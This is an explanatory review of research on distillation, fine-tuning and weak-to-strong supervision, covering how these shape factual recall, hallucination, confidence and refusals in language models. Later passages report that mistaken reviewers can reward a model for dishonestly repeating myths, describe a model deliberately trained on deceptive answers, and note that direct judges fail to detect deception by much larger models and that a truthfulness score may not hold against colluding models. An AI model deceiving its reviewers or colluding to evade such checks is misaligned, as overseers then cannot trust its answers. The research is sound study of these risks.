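The researchers traced the loss to the order in which the student had learned facts. By the start of mid-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most confident, but only 5% in the fifth where the teacher was least confident. The teacher therefore gave little guidance on most of the facts the student still had to learn.

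For example, a training target might give equal weight to the real next word and to the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives the real next word a probability of 0.02, the target for that word is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.51, whereas ordinary training would use 1. Training then pushes the weaker model towards the fact about half as strongly, which is close to what He and colleagues measured for the facts the teacher was least sure of.

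Their remedy, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher only for the 20% of words on which the teacher is most certain, and the original text for the rest. It raised the average reasoning score to 44.7% and kept factual recall at 29.3%. The student kept its reasoning gains through the later stages of training, which used no further distillation, and finished with a recall score of 28.2%, compared with 27.5% for the ordinarily trained model. They did not reword the factual questions to check whether the student still recalled the same facts.

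Once the student has learned the basics, it therefore seems to learn facts at least as well from the original text as from the teacher's probabilities. A teacher could still help by finding or writing text about facts the student hasn't learned, but training on such text has its own risks.

### Learning to answer without the fact

Suppose developers train a student to answer questions about birthdays with dates that only the teacher knows. The student may learn the dates, but it may also learn to answer any birthday question with a date, even for people it knows nothing about. Conversely, if the teacher replies "I don't know" to a question that the student could answer, the student can learn to withhold a fact it knows.

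*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) tested this with two early Llama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions. The training label for a question was the correct answer if the model got it right and "I don't know" if it got it wrong. The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter model twice, once on labels matched to its own knowledge and once on labels matched to the larger model's, and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

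They repeated the test after each of five passes through the training data. The larger model's labels increased wrong answers by 125% on average and right answers by 11%. The table gives the average share of each kind of response over the five passes.

| Labels fitted to | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7-billion-parameter student | 40.2% | 4.0% | 55.8% |
| The 13-billion-parameter model | 44.7% | 8.5% | 46.8% |

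The student trained on the larger model's labels gave about 787 more right answers and about 787 more wrong ones than the student trained on labels fitted to its own knowledge. A test that adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer would score the two equally. If the penalty for a wrong answer were larger, as it should be in medicine, the student trained on labels fitted to its own knowledge would score higher.

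The student still answered more often without the teacher's help, including on questions it had never seen. This counts as a lasting change under the masking test, although it was partly for the worse.

The experiment doesn't prove that the mismatch on individual questions caused the extra errors. The larger model knew more, so its labels contained fewer refusals, and the student may simply have learned to refuse less often. Keeping the number of refusals the same while changing which questions received them would have separated the two explanations. The experiment also used only one pair of models, which were close in size. A larger gap in knowledge would give the student more labels that its own knowledge doesn't support, but the experiment didn't test whether the harm grows with the gap.

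### New facts that damage old ones

Training on new facts can also make a student forget facts it had. Gekhman and colleagues reported this effect in 2024 for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result and looked for the cause.

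They first asked a model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and kept the facts it always got right and the facts it never got right. They then trained it on 8,000 of each and tested it on other facts it had always got right.

In the first pass or two, the model learned the format of the questions, and its accuracy on the untrained facts reached 93%. As it began to learn the new facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. Training it only on facts it already knew caused no such fall. The table shows the final results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

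| Training | New facts learned | Old, untrained facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None included | 96% |
| Known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| Known and new facts, changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | Over 93% | 91% |

A model's attention layers carry information between words. Training only these layers taught the model the question format but almost no new facts. Developers can use this method to teach a style or a task when they don't need to add knowledge.

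In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier copy of the student. The researchers saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts. They then trained the model on everything, with a forward KL penalty that kept its probabilities close to the saved copy's. The model learned nearly all the new facts, and its score on the old ones fell only about 2 points from its peak.

To find out why new facts cause forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented places and their countries. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts with city-like names reduced accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while training on facts with random codes never reduced it by more than 4 points, even with a million facts.

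A shortage of space should have caused forgetting in both cases. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere mainly with old ones about similar things. In their simplified model, learning a fact about one place changes the scores of the answers for another place in proportion to the overlap ρ between the model's internal representations of the two. The chance of forgetting an old fact depends on

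m / (η × √(Σρ² / d))

where m is the original lead of the right answer over its nearest rival, η is the size of the training steps, d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and the sum runs over the new facts. The smaller this ratio, the more likely the model is to forget. A model with fewer dimensions should therefore forget more, although the researchers did not test this prediction across sizes.

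When the number of new facts is fixed, the formula correctly ranks types of names by how much forgetting they cause. With 10,000 facts, forgetting increased with the names' overlap with real cities, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for city-like names. But the formula doesn't predict the amount of forgetting. The average overlap with real cities was 0.45 for codes and 0.71 for city-like names, so Σρ² should be larger for a million codes than for 10,000 city-like names, yet the million codes caused less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative account, and the raw overlap may include features that all the names share.

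*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports similar damage in small models trained on invented biographies. Training on new people quickly corrupted what the models had stored about earlier ones. As soon as the models started to learn facts about particular individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen.

Kaplan and colleagues tested for harm more strictly than for learning. They measured forgetting on facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, but they measured the learning of new facts on the training questions themselves. Some of the 95% could therefore be replies that depend on the exact wording of the training question, which by the masking test would only hide the gap. The researchers also acknowledge that interference could have disrupted the model's recall of the forgotten facts without erasing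 them.

Ordinary training data can cause the same problem even when it isn't meant to teach facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,000 general instructions and replies, accuracy on a set of known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak. With self-distillation, accuracy fell 1.7 points, and another model's human-style quality ratings were slightly better than with ordinary training.

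### Copying the teacher's confidence

A student that learns from text alone is trained as if each next word were the only possible one. Training it to match the teacher's probabilities preserves some of the teacher's uncertainty, which could make the student less likely to state guesses as facts. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, using three students of 7 or 8 billion parameters and teachers from the same model families. They trained each student on a set of general instructions, with and without the teacher's probabilities, and then had both versions summarise news articles.

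Another model scored how well each summary agreed with its article. The table uses the XSum set of BBC articles to compare ordinary fine-tuning with the strongest distillation setting for each student.

| Student | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 77.6% |

The gains were smaller on a second set of articles, from CNN and the Daily Mail, at 0.2 to 1.4 points. Another measure, based on the model's attention to the article, improved for Qwen but fell for Llama-2 on both sets. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

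The students wrote these summaries without the teacher and had not trained on either set of articles, so the benefit lasted beyond training and extended to new material. But the benefit was in faithfulness to a supplied document. Nguyen and colleagues did not test recall from memory, so their results don't show whether soft probabilities reduce invented birthdays.

A student can also learn misplaced confidence from a teacher that has more information. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra help, such as a worked solution. That help can make the teacher almost certain, and the student learns to express the same certainty even though it will have to answer without the help.

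For Qwen3-8B on science questions, the average stated confidence and accuracy were as follows.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 90% | 31% | 59 points |
| After ordinary distillation | 97% | 49% | 48 points |
| After distillation with corrected confidence | 38% | 50% | −12 points |

Distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, because accuracy rose more than confidence. They say distillation makes overconfidence worse, but this gap is their own measure of it. Confidence did move closer to 100%, however, which left less room to mark doubtful answers. On a test of using software tools, the chance that a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09 for Qwen but rose for another model, OLMo 3.

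Their remedy keeps the teacher's reasoning but replaces its confidence. The student attempts each training question several times and is trained to report the share it gets right as its confidence. If it succeeds in three of eight attempts, the target is 0.375. Eight attempts were enough in practice. The improvement carried over to science questions when the student had trained only on tool use, which suggests it had learned more than a set of fixed replies.

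Even a larger teacher that is given only the question can provide bad guidance. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had teachers score right and wrong attempts by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student. On a set of difficult specialist questions, the usual distillation score favoured a wrong attempt over a right one 60% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 66% of the time with a 32-billion-parameter one. On mathematics problems, the figures were about 35% to 39%. Training on these scores would often reinforce the student's errors on specialist questions.

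Zhan and colleagues also altered some teachers so that they kept their own accuracy but taught badly. After distillation from one of these teachers, a Gemma student's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 69% to 28%, and many of its errors were fluent, invented facts. The researchers hypothesize that the student inherited a habit of confident guessing that the teacher had acquired when training rewarded correct answers. The experiment doesn't show how much overconfidence students inherit from unaltered teachers.

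### Fitting refusals to the student

Whether the student should decline a question depends on how likely the student is to be right, which can't be inferred from what the teacher knows. In the earlier pair of models, the student's accuracy is 15% and the teacher's is 45%. If the teacher can answer everything the student can, labels based on the teacher's knowledge would give answers to 45 questions in 100 and "I don't know" to the other 55. The student can answer only 15 of those 45 correctly on its own, so two thirds of the examples that teach it to answer would teach it to state something it doesn't know.

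Labels fitted to the student would contain 15 answers and 85 refusals. The teacher can still help make them by writing questions and marking the student's attempts. If developers want the student to answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right, they can ask the student each question eight times and keep the answer when six or more attempts are correct. A question the student gets right five times would be labelled "I don't know", even if the teacher always answers it correctly.

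This method depends on marking the student's answers accurately. If the teacher accepts a wrong answer, it will train the student to repeat the error, and stronger models often accept wrong answers from smaller models in their own family. Checking against a reliable list of answers, where one exists, is safer than relying on the teacher's memory.

On-policy distillation may also be a poor way to introduce refusals. The small students in *Solving Without Stopping* lost much of their ability to end long reasoning, because the teacher gave a strong signal to stop almost only where a student had already stopped. A student that never writes "I don't know" could similarly get little signal to start. Developers would probably have to train it on written examples of refusals first, as they do in reinforcement learning.

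Wee and Baghdadi showed that trained refusals carry over to new questions, but they did not check whether the student model would also decline reworded or reversed versions of a question it had learned to refuse.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a reliability estimate made for the teacher will be too optimistic for the student in situations that only the teacher could handle. It also found that researchers have hardly tested whether calibration survives distillation into smaller agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps).

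The labels can also go out of date. If later fine-tuning disrupts old facts, or if compression to 4 bits per parameter removes some, the student may keep attempting questions it can no longer answer correctly. Developers would need to measure its knowledge again after each such change, using the version that people will run.

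## When the weaker model supervises the stronger one

People may increasingly have to judge answers from models that know more than they do. A reviewer who marks a chatbot's answers on medieval law will sometimes reward a confident false statement or mark down a true one she has never heard. The model learns from those marks. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model in place of the reviewer. They find that a strong model trained by a weak one often becomes more accurate than its supervisor, mostly by using what it already knew. But few of these experiments require a model to recall a fact.

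### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed the test that most later work follows:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. This score is the ceiling.

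The main measure is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student only as accurate as its supervisor scores 0.

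Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language tests that involved choosing between two labels, for example to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The second was finding the best move in a chess puzzle, and the third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies people will prefer.

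| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the replies, without the preferences |

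According to the paper's introduction, typical recovery on language tests is about half when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4. But in the detailed results, the median is only about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The confidence method raised that median to nearly 80%.

The poor result on reward modelling is the most worrying for hallucination, because developers use reward models to decide which chatbot answers to reinforce. Training on the text of the replies added about 10 to 20 points, but most of the gap remained.

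### Random mistakes and shared misconceptions

A student trained on a supervisor's labels could learn to reproduce them, including the errors. Whether it does depends on the kind of error.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 claims as true or false and gets 300 wrong. In one case, the errors are random. In the other, the 300 claims are popular myths that the supervisor marks as true. Popular belief is correct on the remaining 700 claims. The table shows how many labels a student would match by following each of two rules.

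| Rule the student might learn | Labels matched, random errors | Labels matched, myths |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is true | 700 | 700 |
| Say what most people believe | About 580 | 1,000 |

When the errors are random, no general rule fits the labels better than the truth does, and a student could match the other 300 labels only by memorising them. If the student can already tell true claims from false ones, it may end up far more accurate than its supervisor. When the errors are myths, judging claims by popular belief fits every label, so training favours that rule. The student then gets 70% of similar new claims right, the same as its supervisor, and recovers none of the gap.

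Burns and colleagues ran a version of this test on SciQ, a set of science questions. They first built supervisors whose errors the students could all reproduce, and the students were little more accurate than their supervisors. They then replaced those errors with the same number of random ones, and the students became substantially more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

Errors from real supervisors fell between these extremes. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. On language tests, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the performance gap. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which someone supervising a stronger model in practice would lack.

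The confidence method reduces this copying by mixing the student's own opinion into the training target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.8, which the method rounds up to 1. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65 instead of 0.3, so the student can keep treating the claim as true. This helps if the student was right, but it preserves the student's error if the supervisor was right.

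Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, but Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, because language models learn from text that people wrote. *TruthfulQA* gave an early example, in which the largest models repeated popular myths most often.

A model could also repeat a reviewer's mistake even when it has the right answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (giving correct answers) from honesty (giving the answers one believes). Rewarding correct answers encourages both, but a mistaken reviewer may accidentally reward dishonesty. If a reviewer accepts a certain myth 80% of the time and the correct answer 20% of the time, a model that can predict this gets four times as much reward on average by repeating the myth.

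### Drawing out facts and supplying them

A weak supervisor can help by prompting the student to use a fact that the student has stored but does not produce, or by supplying a fact the student lacks. Burns and colleagues hoped for the first. They expected the large model to have the relevant knowledge already, so the labels only had to show it which task to perform.

Supplying facts is harder because errors in the labels do not average out in the same way. A student can learn a general rule, such as "mark true claims as true", from thousands of labels even if many are wrong. But birthdays follow no rule, so labels about other people's birthdays do not help the student correct a wrong birthday.

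Asking the supervisor the same question repeatedly would help if its errors were independent. With nine independent answers, each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But *DE-Venus* (2026) points out that a model can repeat the same wrong answer, and a majority vote then reinforces it.

Goel and colleagues tried to measure the two effects separately. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the language tests. The accuracies below are averages over all the pairs and tests.

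| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels (ceiling) | 86.3% |

Based on these averages, the students recovered about 46% of the gap. On questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the students were right 71.9% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to drawing out knowledge the students already had. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the students were right 42.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

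The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. These tests offer two possible labels, so a student guessing at random would be right half the time. Two training runs of the same model can also disagree on close questions, and the student might get some of them right without learning anything from the supervisor. Students did gain more on tests where their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's, which fits the idea that supervisors passed on some knowledge. But the correlation between overlap and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

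SciQ comes closer than most of these tests to asking about facts. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and two supervisors on SciQ and on BoolQ, which is a set of yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage. The method trains the student to predict whether it knows an answer. When it probably does, it learns from its own label. Otherwise, it learns from the supervisor's label, which is adjusted to agree better with the labels of similar questions.

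| Supervisor and test | Supervisor | Student, supervisor's labels | Student, selective method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% |

With ordinary training on SciQ, the student recovered about 45% of the gap under either supervisor, but it got 22% of the questions wrong with GPT-2's labels and 12% wrong with Qwen's. The recovered share alone is therefore a poor guide to how many errors remain. On BoolQ, GPT-2's labels were nearly useless.

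The selective method helped in every case, but it needs correct labels from some other test to teach the student what it knows. *Trust Functions* (2026), which also needs some correct labels, instead learns which of the supervisor's labels are reliable and trains the student only on those. Neither method can help much with questions that both models get wrong.

### Finding true answers without labels

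If the strong model already has the knowledge, the supervisor's labels may be unnecessary. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) was an early attempt to do without them. The method looks inside a model for a signal that takes strongly opposite values for a claim and its negation.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead have a model label a whole set of claims so that the labels fit together. They score a set of labels by

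U = α × P − I

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both marked true, and α sets the balance. The search starts with a few random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds likeliest given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises and occasionally even if U falls, so that it doesn't get stuck. Finally, the model trains on the finished labels.

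They tested this on *TruthfulQA* with a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model, which had to judge whether each proposed answer was true.

| Source of the labels | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 92.0% |
| The model's own labels, chosen to fit together | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 81.9% |
| The 2022 method | 63.0% |

The model must have been able to recognise most of these myths already, because it reached almost the same accuracy without anyone telling it which answers were true. However, Wen and colleagues could not check whether the test's answers were in Llama's training data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama fell further short of the accuracy reached with correct labels, as expected if the method can only draw out knowledge a model already has.

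Another of their tests suggests that random errors can do harm. They added random errors to correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels, then put each set in the prompt as examples. The model's own labels worked much better. Its own mistakes probably fall mostly on claims it would have misjudged anyway, while random errors also fall on claims it would have judged correctly. A prompt may also hold too few examples for random errors to average out.

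The method finds whichever idea best organises the labels, which may not be truth. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than chance at finding it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a more troubling failure, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was asked whether statements in LIAR, a collection from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, were factually correct. With nearly every method tried, the model's verdicts followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy, although the two were uncorrelated in the data.

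Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no correct label. A good method would give the value judgments middling scores, but every method scored them about as confidently as the mathematics. The study tested prompts and simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, but not further training. One of the prompting methods was similar to Wen and colleagues' search but needed less computation, so the success on *TruthfulQA* may not carry over to political claims.

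### From judging claims to answering questions

Almost all of this evidence comes from classification. In one SciQ item, the proposed name for the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles is "respiratory sacs". A model can mark that as false without being able to produce "alveoli". These tests also require a verdict on every claim, so they don't measure how often a student would decline to answer, and nobody can calculate a hallucination rate from them.

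*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trustworthiness passes from a weak model to a strong one. It defined trustworthiness as fairness, privacy and robustness to altered inputs, and did not measure hallucination. Fairness and robustness improved when the researchers trained both models for them, but privacy did not carry over.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents search for better training methods. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the task was predicting which chat replies people prefer. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production-scale Claude model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

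Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, come closer to ordinary question answering, because their models wrote free-form answers. Their supervisor is a very small model that never judges whether an answer is true. It only predicts one model's answer, with and without seeing another's:

score = log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer)

If seeing the first answer raises the probability of the second from 2% to 8%, the first answer scores log 4, or about 1.4. The idea is that an honest, informative answer predicts what other models will write better than a lie does.

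To test it, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, using a supervisor with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy on questions from 85 subjects and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In a separate test, models that judged answers directly did worse than chance at detecting deception when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

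The damaged model had known the answers before it was trained to deceive, so the later training again drew out knowledge the model already had. The later training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been taught to deceive. The questions also covered mathematics and general reasoning, so the result does not measure factual recall alone.

The score has no direct connection to the truth either. Qiu and colleagues prove that no model gains by lying alone when the others are honest and all share the same expectations, but the proof does not cover models that collude. Models that sincerely share a misconception could also score well, since each one's wrong answer helps predict the others'. The training experiment used answers from four copies of the same model, which would have shared many misconceptions.
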